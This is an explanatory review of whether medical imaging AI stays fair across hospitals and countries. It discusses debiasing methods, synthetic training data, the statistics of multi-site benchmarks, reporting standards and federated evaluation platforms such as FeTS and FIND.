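The correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness at other sites was 0.98 for detecting effusion across age groups, and −0.50 for detecting pneumothorax across groups defined by race and sex. Where the correlation is negative, a hospital elsewhere that picks the model that was fairest in Boston will tend to get one of the less fair models for its own patients.

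These correlations provide little evidence about race outside the United States. Of the outside collections, only CheXpert records race, so all eight pairs for race involve a move from Boston to Stanford. For the age results, the researchers pooled the outside collections. Based on the numbers in their paper, NIH supplied about 40% of the outside images of people aged 18 to 40 but under 2% of those of people over 80, so an age gap in the pooled data partly reflects differences between hospitals.

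One example follows a single model, trained at Stanford by the ordinary method, to Boston. At Stanford, the share of sick people it labelled "No Finding" differed by only 0.1 points between women and men. In Boston, that share was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men. The new gap is the old one plus the difference between the two changes:

0.1 + (3.9 − 0.8) = 3.2 points

A correction at Stanford could have reduced only the first term, which was already close to zero. Yang and colleagues found that the second term was substantial in every task and grouping they broke down this way. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, concludes that monitoring fairness where a model is used may be more useful than a developer's guarantee.

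### Choosing the model that reveals least about the patient

A hospital without its own labelled images has to choose a model from the results at the developer's site. Yang and colleagues tested eight rules for making that choice, considering only models whose AUC on the developer's data was within 5% of the best ordinarily trained model's. They then compared the model each rule picked with the fairest one available at the outside site, and calculated how much larger the picked model's fairness gap was there.

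Two rules for choosing a model did better on average than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original site. Both pick the model whose features make it hardest for a simple classifier to predict the patient's group. Among the training methods, DANN, which is designed to remove information about the patient's group from the features, had the smallest average excess gap.

The paper plots the size of the advantage, but its text gives only p-values for it, some below 10⁻⁹⁰. The comparison covers 42 combinations of site, task and grouping, and no rank test on 42 results per rule could produce p-values that small. Like those in the CheXzero study, the p-values seem to come from resampled results and overstate the evidence. Of the 42 combinations, 16 come from Spain or Vietnam, and none of those 16 involves race.

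The rule also rests on a correlation. In Boston, models that revealed more about age, race or sex had larger fairness gaps, but as the earlier tests on untrained networks showed, a model can contain such information without using it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that removing all of it can do harm. Take groups A and B from the earlier example, where 40% and 10% of people are sick. A perfect model would flag 40% of A and 10% of B. A model with no information about the group has to flag the same share of both, say 25%. It then misses at least 15 sick people per 100 in A and raises at least 15 false alarms per 100 in B. In general, if e is the share of wrong answers in a group and π its prevalence,

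e(A) + e(B) ≥ |π(A) − π(B)|

Removing the information separately among the sick and the healthy, as CDANN tries to do, avoids this. It gives both groups the same sensitivity and specificity. Parikh and colleagues prove that this equality still holds after a change in prevalence, provided that sick people in each group produce the same mix of images as before, and healthy people do too. A different scanner or later diagnosis can break that condition, as with the correction by Bayes' theorem.

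Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches on Stanford X-rays after discarding half the images of women who had the disease, to make prevalence differ between the sexes.

| Training | Fluid in the lungs: AUC | Fluid in the lungs: gap in error rates | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 10 points | 0.85 | 9 points |
| Sex information removed overall | 0.83 | 5 points | 0.84 | 5 points |
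| Removed separately among sick and healthy | 0.83 | 2 points | 0.84 | 1 point |

Parikh and colleagues found that removing information overall widened the gap in error rates in four of their five non-medical datasets but halved it on these X-rays. A classifier could still predict sex from the X-ray features with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98, so the removal was incomplete. They suggest that incomplete removal also explains the benefits in earlier studies. That would fit DANN's good results outside Boston, and it makes keeping only the information the task needs a safer target than keeping none.

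A diagnostic task can need more information about a patient's group in one place than in another. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (2025) recommends that an expert judge whether each link between group and diagnosis is fair before anyone removes it. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease through poverty, for example, and that this link can vary with geography. A correction built for Boston therefore removes a pattern that may be weaker, absent or reversed in another country.

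### Do American race categories mean anything to a model abroad?

Methods such as DANN can only remove information about categories that are labelled in their training data. In *Lost in Translation*, a 2026 conference abstract, Bachina, Garin and colleagues examined whether those categories are recognisable in images from other countries. They trained networks to predict sex, age or race from American chest X-rays, then tested them on seven collections from Brazil, Spain, India, Japan, China and Vietnam. In most of these, the AUC stayed above 0.90 for sex and 0.80 for age.

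The race classifiers worked across American hospitals, with AUCs above 0.82. Similar classifiers in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* scored between 0.91 and 0.98 when moved between Boston, Stanford and a third American dataset. Abroad, however, the first classifiers' predictions differed substantially from each country's racial make-up, and Bachina and colleagues infer that the networks may not be detecting a biological sign that holds everywhere.

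The predictions of patients' race were compared with census figures, not with patients' own records. This matters little for the Asian collections. Over 99% of people in those countries would count as Asian in the US census, so nearly all the patients must too. It matters much more in Spain and Brazil. There, 79% and 43.5% of the population would count as White, and the patients of one hospital can differ from the country as a whole.

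The researchers also used different measures. For sex and age, they tested how well the networks ranked patients, but for race abroad they counted predictions, which depend on how common each group was in training. In the Boston collection, images of White patients outnumber those of Asian patients by about 20 to one. Suppose an image is ten times as typical of Asian patients as of White ones. A well-calibrated classifier would still predict White, because the odds of Asian to White would be only about 10 to 20. Some of the failure may therefore be the familiar threshold problem rather than a lost ability to tell the groups apart.

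A correction that stops a model from distinguishing Black and White patients in Boston does not ensure that the model will be fair to groups in Hanoi or São Paulo. The groups at risk at another site may be ones that American data does not label, such as former gold miners with silicosis. Corrections for age and sex may transfer better, since networks can recognise both abroad, but Yang and colleagues' results show that this does not guarantee equal error rates.

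### Distorted and synthetic images

Some remedies change the training images instead of the training rule. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays, hoping to hide demographic features while leaving signs of disease visible. The method needs no demographic labels, and it can work without retraining if the model averages its answers over several distorted copies of each new image.

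Training on distorted images reduced the difference in error rates between racial groups in Boston from 5.5 to 5.2 points, between age groups from 20.8 to 17.9, and between the sexes from 2.7 to 2.1. These changes are small compared with their margins of error. It is also doubtful that the distortion worked by hiding demographic information, because the largest relative improvement was for sex, which a network could still predict from the distorted images with an AUC of 0.986. These results come from the home hospital, so they do not show that the improvement would hold at other hospitals.

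The evidence from outside sites is better for synthetic images. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained an image generator on Stanford X-rays and used its output to train a classifier. On NIH images, which neither model was trained on, the average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2% and the difference in AUC between the sexes fell by 44.6%. The race gap fell by 31.7%, but they could measure it only at Stanford.

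A skin disease classifier was trained on American photographs that included at most 100 from the less common sex. Adding synthetic images raised its sensitivity for skin cancers in an Australian collection by 63.5% in relative terms and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. The test was only partly external, because the image generator had learned from unlabelled Australian photographs. The result suggests that a hospital could help a developer by sharing unlabelled images.

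Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic Data*, tested a fairness correction at more sites. They trained a generator on about 67,000 Boston X-rays to produce an image from a patient's age, race, sex and report summary. They used it to make 565,154 images, with equal numbers of women and men and a more even racial mix. They then trained a classifier on these images, followed by the real Boston ones. The table compares this classifier with one trained only on the real images. Each gap in the table is the difference between the best and worst results among eight groups defined by age and sex.

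| Tested on | AUC | Gap in AUC, points | Gap in underdiagnosis, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (home) | 0.772 → 0.798 | 11.0 → 10.4 | 61 → 52 |
| Stanford | 0.700 → 0.732 | 11.4 → 8.5 | 43 → 35 |
| NIH | 0.661 → 0.726 | 21.0 → 16.8 | 35 → 27 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.721 → 0.781 | 29.5 → 31.5 | 60 → 49 |

AUC improved in all eight groups at every site, so the gaps did not shrink at the expense of better-served patients. The underdiagnosis gap fell everywhere, but in Spain it was still 49 points, and the AUC gap grew slightly, possibly by chance. AUC also rose on Vietnamese images, from 0.641 to 0.683, but most of those images lack the age or sex data needed to compare groups.

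The researchers did not compare their balanced set with an unbalanced synthetic set of the same size, so it is unclear how much the demographic balance contributed. The extra training alone may explain much of the gain. The original classifier was also weak, which left more room to improve. All the synthetic patients derive from one American hospital, and 9.2% of the attempted images failed because a classifier did not detect the requested race. *FairGen* (2026), another generator, improved some but not all measures of fairness on three outside collections.

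### Training on several sources

Adding real images from other hospitals seems the most direct remedy. The pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained on two hospitals did best at a third, but Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding a hospital's images can also make a model worse. For nine labels and every pairing of four public collections, they trained networks on one collection and then added the second. They scored each model by its lowest accuracy across four groups, the sick and the healthy at each of the two hospitals.

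Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered the worst group's accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the test included that hospital. With the total number of images held constant, it did so in 51% of cases. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom a guess based on the hospital alone would classify correctly and fell for the others, as happens when a network uses the hospital as a shortcut. Results usually got worse for pneumonia, which is hard to see, and almost always improved for enlarged hearts. Discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often but not always helped.

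These groups are not demographic. On demographic gaps, *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) cites Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues as showing that training on three American collections together halved the gaps by sex, age and race. The tests used images from the same three collections, so they do not show whether the gaps would also shrink at another hospital. *Development and validation of a deep learning model for detecting signs of tuberculosis* (2024) comes closer to multi-country training, using X-rays from medical examinations of immigrants and refugees before they travelled to the United States. Its models did well on several external datasets, but that is evidence about accuracy, not about gaps between groups.

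A hospital can also make the correction itself. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest, based on their results on racial gaps, checking each group's threshold before retraining the model. They cite a study in which Lotter narrowed a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for front-to-back and back-to-front X-rays. That adjustment requires no race labels, so it is easier to repeat in countries that do not record race.

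*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that read ultrasound scans in pregnancy and found none that had validated a fairness correction prospectively, on new patients. Only 11 of the studies compared groups of mothers, and five of those found significant gaps of more than five points.

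## What must a multi-country benchmark contain to expose these failures?

A benchmark is a fixed test set with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models on equal terms. In medical imaging, many benchmarks start as competitions, called challenges. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) studied 249 challenges from 2018 to 2023, which included 458 tasks. American data appeared in 70% of the tasks, Chinese data in 16% and African data in 1.0%. The median task drew on one centre and two imaging devices. MRI was the most common type of image, at 35% of tasks. Reinke and colleagues say this favours rich health systems over those that rely on X-rays and ultrasound.

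Most challenges also published too little about their patients to show which groups a model fails. Organisers reported patients' ages in 26% of tasks, often only as an average, and their sex in 30%. They did not name the imaging device in 43%. They may have had some of this information without publishing it. Benchmarks for medical AI that answers written questions have similar gaps. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that only 25 queries in these benchmarks (0.13%) concerned tuberculosis.

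### Which countries, and which clinics?

Two facilities in one country can differ as much as two countries. In South Africa, for example, CAD4TB needed a much lower threshold in the national survey than at a clinic.

Organisers should therefore choose sites with the conditions that have made models fail. A tuberculosis benchmark could combine places with high and low rates of HIV, places where many people have had tuberculosis before, a mining region, and clinics with old or portable X-ray machines. Each country needs at least two facilities, because with only one, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the country or the facility.

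The benchmark should include district clinics because their patients differ from those at teaching hospitals. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, give an example from outside imaging. The Wells score, which estimates a patient's risk of a blood clot in a deep vein, was developed with hospital outpatients. Of the patients it classed as low-risk, 3% had a clot in the original hospital setting but 12% did in primary care, a difference that tests in more hospitals might never have revealed.

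Even a well-documented collection can have this weakness. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* describes 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six Indian cancer centres, with each patient's age, gender and ethnicity. People usually reach a cancer centre after someone has suspected cancer, so a model's performance on these images is a poor guide to its performance in a village clinic.

Spreading the same number of patients over more countries gives a more precise estimate of average performance. Suppose a model's sensitivity varies between countries with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and between facilities in the same country with a standard deviation of three. A benchmark tests the model on 100 people with the disease at each of 24 facilities. If the facilities are in four countries, the average sensitivity has a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points. If they are in 12 countries,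 the margin is 2.8 points. However, each extra country requires its own ethics approvals and contracts.

### Deciding who is sick

If each site's own doctors supply the diagnoses, a benchmark cannot separate a model's errors from local differences in how doctors read images. Changing only the reader altered the silicosis results for the former gold miners. The best reference standard is a test that does not involve reading the image, such as a sputum culture for tuberculosis, done with the same protocol at every site. Laboratories vary too, so organisers should send them all identical samples and compare the results.

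For diseases with no such test, one panel with members from several of the countries should read the images from every site, in random order and without knowing each image's origin or the model's output. If local radiologists also read their own site's images, the difference between the two sets of readings will show how much of an apparent failure comes from local reading habits. Challenges rarely allow this check. The median task had two annotators per case, and 74% of tasks had no information on how much the annotators disagreed.

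### What to record about each patient

The records should include age, sex, symptoms, other relevant illnesses and the reason for the examination. For each image, they should include the make and model of the machine, its settings and, for an X-ray, the view. Without these image details, a performance gap caused by different machines could be mistaken for one caused by differences between patients.

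Local teams should decide which other groups to record, since American race categories may mean little in Hanoi or Lagos. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* presents the recommendations of STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data. It notes that countries define race and ethnicity differently and that tribe or caste may matter more in some places. Wherever possible, people should report their own group. In southern Africa, former miners would be a useful category, but a standard demographic form would not identify them.

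STANDING Together also recommends that researchers name in advance the groups a model might serve badly, then look for problems in other groups. With 40 groups and no real differences, about two would show a "significant" gap by chance, so a gap in a group that nobody named in advance needs confirmation in new patients. Organisers should compare groups within each site before pooling the results, because pooling can create gaps, as it did with the Boston and Stanford X-rays.

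### Hidden images, fixed thresholds and unreadable pictures

Developers who have the test images can train on them, as happened with the public part of the multinational chest X-ray benchmark. Even if the labels are removed, a team can label the images itself or tune its model to their appearance. It is safer for the organisers to run the developers' models themselves. Challenge organisers have moved towards this. Until 2021, they asked only for a model's answers in more than 70% of tasks each year, but by 2023, they asked for the algorithm or its code in 75% of tasks.

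A private test can still contain material that a model has seen in training. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of benchmarks for medical language models, includes a private set of 312 diagnostic cases adapted from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model may have learned from the originals. Images that have never left the hospital avoid this problem. Organisers should also limit how often a team can enter, because a team that submits 20 versions and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck.

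Outsiders cannot find mistakes in images that a benchmark keeps secret. Researchers discovered a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases only because they could open the files. Organisers could release a few images from each site and let independent auditors inspect the rest.

Developers should also fix their threshold before the test. At each site, the organisers can then report the AUC, plus the sensitivity and specificity at both the fixed threshold and a new one chosen on local patients. These results show whether a new threshold would be enough to correct a failure. The patients used to choose the new threshold must not also be in the test set. The seven-country tuberculosis study used the same patients to choose its local thresholds and to test them.

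Unreadable images should count as failures. Suppose 100 sick people attend a clinic, the software cannot read 10 of their images, and it flags 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 90% if the benchmark's organisers drop the unreadable images and 81% if they count them as missed. *InclusionMed* similarly scores a run as a failure if it is still invalid after several retries. A programme that refers everyone with an unreadable image would catch those 10 people, so the organisers should also report how many extra referrals this would take.

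When people cannot read an image but the software accepts it, the benchmark needs a diagnosis from another source, such as an eye examination with pupil-dilating drops, to check the software's answer.

### How many patients does each site need?

If n sick people at a site take part and the model's sensitivity is Se, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[Se × (1 − Se) / n]

The table gives the margin for a sensitivity of 90% and the number of people a site would have to test to find that many cases.

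| Sick people at the site | Margin of error | People to test at 10% prevalence | People to test at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 points | 250 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 8 points | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 6 points | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 4 points | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 400 | 3 points | 4,000 | 40,000 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many sick people. If a site tests 100 sick people and the true sensitivity there is 80%, its result would be clearly below 90% about three-quarters of the time. If the true sensitivity is 85%, this would happen only about a quarter of the time with 100 sick people, but about four-fifths of the time with 400. A benchmark with 100 sick people per site would therefore reveal most large failures but miss most moderate ones.

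Riley and colleagues cite 100 cases as the suggested minimum for an external test, and 200 for assessing calibration. In a review of 78 external tests of prediction models, 46% had fewer than 100. In the challenges that Reinke and colleagues studied, the median classification task had 200 test images. Even if half of those showed disease, the whole benchmark would have only 100 cases, the suggested minimum for a single site.

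Measuring sensitivity within a patient group requires an even larger sample. If 20 of the 100 sick people at a site have HIV, the margin of error on the model's sensitivity for them is about 13 percentage points. Combining ten such sites would give 200 sick people with HIV and reduce the margin on their average sensitivity to about four points, but that average could still include a site where the model misses the disease in most of these patients.

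### What an enriched sample distorts

At 1% prevalence, a sample of 10,000 people contains about 9,900 healthy ones, far more than organisers need to measure specificity. They can save work by using an enriched sample, which has a larger share of sick people than the clinic does. With 100 sick and 300 healthy people, they could measure a specificity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

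Enrichment does not bias sensitivity, specificity or AUC, provided the sick and healthy groups are each sampled at random from the clinic's sick and healthy patients. It distorts every measure that depends on prevalence, including accuracy, the F1 score and calibration. For a model with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, half of the people flagged in the enriched sample would be sick, compared with 3% in the clinic. The organisers should use the clinic's real prevalence to calculate this percentage.

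The ratio of sick to healthy people should also be the same at every site. Otherwise, a model can raise its pooled AUC by recognising which hospital an image came from, as in the early pneumonia study.

Taking the extra patients from a different source distorts the results more. If the sick people come from a referral hospital and the healthy ones from staff check-ups, the model only has to separate severe disease from clear lungs. The tests of tuberculosis models showed that this is much easier than the clinic's task.

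To find the people who are sick, researchers can give a laboratory test to everyone who has symptoms or an X-ray that a human reader finds abnormal, plus a random sample of the rest. This costs less than testing all 10,000 people. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 people have symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, and 95 of them have tuberculosis. The laboratory also tests 800 of the other 8,000 and finds one case. Because only one in ten of that group was tested, the one case represents about 10, and the estimated total is 105.

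Suppose the model flagged 90 of the 95 and missed the additional case. Its sensitivity appears to be 95% if the organisers ignore the 8,000, and about 86% if they include them. This method needs 2,800 laboratory tests instead of 10,000, but the result is much less certain. One case in 800 is compatible with as many as 55 cases among the 8,000. If the model missed all of those, its sensitivity would be 60%. The organisers can narrow the range only by testing more people who seem healthy. They should not use the model's score to decide whom to test, because the laboratory would then tend to find cases the model had already caught.

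### How an average hides a failing site

In another invented example, organisers test two models at six sites in six countries, with 400 sick people at each site. Each model finds 2,112 of the 2,400 sick people.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at the six sites | 91%, 90%, 89%, 87%, 86%, 85% | 94%, 93%, 92%, 92%, 91%, 66% |
| Average | 88% | 88% |
| Worst site | 85% | 66% |
| 95% prediction interval for a new site | 80–93% | 52–99% |

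A benchmark that published only the average would rank the models equal, even though model B misses a third of the sick people at one site. Treating all 2,400 people as one sample would also give a margin of error of only 1.3 points, which is much too small for predicting the result at a seventh site.

A prediction interval is the range in which a new site's result should fall 95% of the time. To calculate it, the organisers convert each site's sensitivity to log-odds, ln[Se / (1 − Se)], which keeps the final range between 0% and 100%. If m is the mean of these values, s their standard deviation and k the number of sites, the interval is

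m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

Here t is a multiplier that allows for s being estimated from few sites, and it is 2.57 for six sites. Converting the two ends back to percentages gives the ranges in the table.

The formula assumes that the sites' results follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale. Model B's results do not, because five are close together and one is far away. Its interval is therefore only a rough warning, and finding out what is different about the sixth site would be more useful. A hospital that resembles the other five might reasonably prefer model B, so the organisers should publish every site's result as well as the summaries.

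The worst site's result is easy to understand, but it depends on luck and on the number of sites. If a model's true sensitivity were 90% at all of 20 sites, and each site had 100 sick people, the lowest measured sensitivity would typically be about 84%. A benchmark with more sites would therefore make the same model look worse. Retesting the model at the worst site with new patients would show whether the failure was real.

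Riley and colleagues show that a model can be accurate on average and still have a wide prediction interval. Their examples are models that use patients' records instead of images, but the statistics are the same. Across 12 studies, one model for diagnosing deep vein clots predicted an average of 1.02 cases for each one observed. The prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72, so the model could predict little more than a third of the true number of cases there, or almost three times as many.

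QRISK2, a score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, had an average AUC of 0.83 across 364 British general practices. The large number of practices made this average very precise, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for the AUC in a new practice was much wider, at 0.76 to 0.88.

### How much do a few countries reveal about the next one?

With few countries, the organisers have little information about how much results vary. The table shows the prediction interval for a model whose sensitivity has a standard deviation of five percentage points across the tested countries, using percentages instead of log-odds for simplicity. The last column shows the largest share of all countries in which the model could still fail after passing in every country tested.

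| Countries tested | Prediction interval around the average | Share of countries that could still fail the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±25 points | Up to 63% |
| 5 | ±15 points | Up to 45% |
| 10 | ±12 points | Up to 26% |
| 20 | ±11 points | Up to 14% |
| 50 | ±10 points | Up to 6% |

If the model would fail in a share f of all countries, the chance that it passes in all of k randomly chosen countries is (1 − f)ᵏ. The last column gives the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%. A model that passes in all five of five tested countries could therefore still fail in almost half of the world's countries.

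The prediction interval stops shrinking at about 10 points on either side, because more testing cannot remove real variation between countries. The main benefit of going from five countries to 20 is a more reliable estimate of that variation.

Both calculations assume that the organisers chose the countries at random, which no benchmark does. Countries that take part tend to have research hospitals, ethics committees and working equipment, and a model may make fewer errors on their images. Riley and colleagues recommend holding back at least 20 sites when a dataset is large enough, and choosing them in advance to cover a wide range of patients and settings. Choosing sites deliberately makes the benchmark more likely to include difficult places, but the percentages in the table are then only a rough guide.

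A benchmark that shows why a model fails is more useful than one that only covers many countries. If sensitivity falls steadily as HIV becomes more common, a health ministry can estimate the model's sensitivity in an untested country from its HIV rate. Finding such a pattern takes many sites, because with six sites and five possible causes, almost any explanation will fit. The pattern also does not help a country whose conditions lie outside the range tested, which is one reason a good benchmark result may not be enough for scale-up.

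### Documentation and reporting standards

STANDING Together has 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting a dataset and 11 on using one. The documentation should explain where the data came from, how its makers selected the patients, which groups are missing and why, who assigned the labels, and how devices may have affected groups differently. STANDING Together warns that sampling from large urban hospitals can leave out people in remote areas. Users of the data should name groups in advance and report performance for each, with its margin of error. The project consulted an advisory group from 14 countries, including low- and middle-income ones, to make the recommendations usable outside rich countries.

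Other standards cover how researchers report a test. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents a checklist that more than 240 people helped develop. Its items include whether the researchers set the threshold in advance, why they chose the reference standard, which devices they used, how they handled unclear results, and whether the test patients resemble the product's intended patients.

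TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* says that test data should represent the people on whom a model will be used. Of the 200 people who answered the second survey on its contents, 179 were from Europe or North America and one was from Africa.

The closest match to a multi-country benchmark is TRIPOD-Cluster, a checklist for data from several hospitals, regions or countries. Debray, Collins and colleagues warn in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023) that ignoring differences between sites can make performance estimates highly misleading, so the checklist covers how much performance varies between sites. As an example of good reporting, the explanatory paper of the same title includes a study that gave an average with both its confidence interval and a prediction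 interval.

These checklists help readers learn more about a study, but they do not guarantee a good test. A study of one hospital could follow STARD-AI completely. Researchers can also leave items blank. In one team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study that used sound recordings, the items on sample size and on bias and fairness are blank, although the fairness item applies only if the researchers made such an assessment. A benchmark's organisers can be stricter by refusing to score a model that comes without a fixed threshold, or to admit a site that has not recorded its patients' ages.

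Reinke and colleagues are updating BIAS, a reporting guideline for imaging challenges, to include demographic details, representativeness and licensing. Licensing matters because other researchers cannot lawfully reuse data on unclear terms. Among the 398 tasks with terms clear enough to assess, 80% had a problem with their licence or access conditions. Sixteen percent had no licence, and 8% had a licence but the data were no longer available.

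### What privacy, labelling and consent cost

Expert labelling takes a lot of time. If 20 sites each supply 400 images and three specialists read every one, the 24,000 readings will take 800 hours at two minutes each, and resolving disagreements would add more. Countries with few radiologists cannot easily spare that time, and sending the images to readers abroad raises legal problems. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* notes that few data protection laws in low- and middle-income countries explicitly cover sending research data across borders. The Indian programme it describes also budgets for later releases, in which staff score new images and update the records.

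Access to existing data can be expensive too. In 2016, Riley and colleagues reported that a licence for a large database of British general practice records cost £255,000 a year, or about £130,000 for universities. UK Biobank, a research collection, charged about £1,500 per application, but it had recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so it could not have been used to test a model on young adults or the very old.

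Consent affects who is in the benchmark. STANDING Together recommends recording what patients were told about the use of their data and whether they agreed. If members of a mistreated minority refuse more often, a benchmark limited to people who consent will contain too few of them, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Organisers can at least count refusals by group, if the ethics committee allows it.

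The details that make a benchmark useful for studying fairness also make its patients easier to identify. An 85-year-old woman from a small tribe may be identifiable even without her name if she is the only such patient at a named clinic. In some countries, revealing a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. STANDING Together advises publishing totals instead of individual records where identification could endanger people.

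Keeping the images at each hospital and sending the model there avoids some of these risks. The hospital runs the model and returns only counts, such as the number of sick women the model missed. Every site then needs suitable computers and trained staff, which a district clinic may not have. Developers must also trust the hospital with their software. Small counts can still identify people, so hospitals may withhold any group with fewer than, say, 10 patients. Organisers can combine such groups across sites before publication, but only if the sites define them the same way.

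## Which testing platforms and datasets span several countries or facilities, and what have they found?

FIND, the Geneva organisation that ran the software for the seven-country tuberculosis study, owns the existing platform closest to the benchmark described above. *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024) describes its collection as almost 20,000 chest X-rays from five WHO regions. The German research ministry funded it.

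FIND tests software on a secure platform without giving developers the X-rays, and developers lose access to it during the test. FIND can therefore reuse the same X-rays to test each new version of a product, without recruiting more patients. Published evaluations name the products, so a health ministry can see which ones met WHO's target.

The X-rays come from published research studies, where staff may take better pictures than in a busy clinic. Arentz and Ruhwald do not report patients' ages or the number of patients at each site. Without these, outsiders cannot check whether the collection includes children, or whether it has enough people with HIV or past tuberculosis, the groups in which software did worst.

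In 2018, WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another United Nations agency, set up a focus group to benchmark AI for many diseases on hidden test data. It closed in 2023, and the two agencies replaced it with the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which they run with the World Intellectual Property Organization. The initiative works mainly on guidance and on helping countries adopt AI. Neither the focus group nor the initiative appears to have published a comparison of imaging models across countries.

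### Brain tumour models at 32 institutions

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge is the largest test so far in which the images stayed with the institutions that owned them. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of its 2022 edition, which tested 41 models on MRI scans of 2,625 brain tumour patients from 32 institutions on six continents. Five models were new entries, and 36 came from an earlier competition.

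The test ran on MedPerf, an open-source platform built by a consortium from more than 20 companies, 20 academic institutions and nine hospitals. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) explain how it works in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. Each hospital converts its images to a common format and registers the dataset with a central server, but keeps the images. The hospital then downloads the model, packaged with everything needed to run it. It tests the model on its own computers, which can be offline at the time, and sends only the scores back to the organisers.

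MedPerf relies on hospitals for patient data and diagnoses, so the quality of those data limits the quality of any benchmark run on the platform. Two of its first pilot studies used public datasets in place of hospitals.

Models in FeTS had to outline three regions: the whole tumour including the swelling around it, the tumour's core, and the part that brightens after an injection of contrast dye. The organisers compared each outline with an expert's, using the Dice score and the distance between the two boundaries. They ranked the models at each institution and then averaged the ranks, giving every institution equal weight.

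Most models did well at most institutions. The top-ranked model's median Dice score was mostly above 0.9, while agreement between two human experts is typically about 0.83. But scores were lower at several institutions, including numbers 10, 11, 16 and 30, usually for the core and the bright region. The leading models had similar scores at any one institution, so a hospital with poor results would have gained little by switching to another of them. The average ranks don't show this kind of failure, because some model ranks first at an institution even if all of them do badly there.

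The top-ranked model did very badly on some patients, both at institutions that had supplied its training data and at new ones. Zenk and colleagues examined some of the worst cases and found that models had mistaken signs of other brain diseases for swelling, missed small bright spots away from the main tumour, and marked seemingly random tissue as dead.

FeTS could not establish why some institutions had worse results. Unlike *BenchX*, it had little information about its patients or scanners. The paper also identifies institutions only by number, so readers cannot look up how the models did in Nigeria, even though its contributors include radiologists in Ibadan, Lagos and Kano. BraTS-Africa remains the better source on African scans.

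### Errors in the expert outlines

Some of the apparent failures may have been errors in the reference standard. After the challenge, one organiser looked through the outlines for 1,201 patients from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125, or 10.4%. Some outlines were empty or very crude, and 43 wrongly included blood in the bright region. Zenk and colleagues removed the 125 cases, which did not change the results much. But nobody checked the outlines for the other patients in the same way, and those patients were more than half of the total. If their outlines had major errors equally often, about 150 faulty outlines remained in the test.

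Comparing expert outlines with a good model's output can speed up the search for errors. The 20% of cases with the lowest Dice scores contained 54% of all cases with major errors. A person still has to check each of these cases, because removing every case where the model and the expert disagree would also remove cases the model got wrong.

The way most institutions produced their outlines may also have favoured some models. Staff started from an outline made by three earlier models and corrected it. If they overlooked a mistake, a new model that made the same mistake would have scored better than one that got it right. One of the three earlier models used a method called nnU-Net, as did seven of the nine highest-ranked entries. Those entries may instead have ranked highly because nnU-Net is good at the task, since it has done well in many other competitions.

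Running the test was also laborious. Setting up the software took several weeks of emails and video calls, and five institutions could run only some of the models, mostly because their graphics processors were incompatible. Computing time was less of a problem, since one machine could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours, or about 75 seconds per model for each patient.

Scores were lower in a later edition, in 2024, when the best of six teams had mean Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76, according to *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*. That edition compared ways of training one model across many hospitals, so the lower scores do not mean that brain tumour models had got worse.

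### Retinal photographs from one diverse city

*Trustworthy evaluation of clinical AI for analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes the London platform for retinal AI, which also runs the software where the images are held. Commercial products grade photographs from the north-east London diabetic eye screening programme inside a secure computing environment. In the London evaluation mentioned earlier, MONA detected a smaller share of referable disease than it did in Tanzania.

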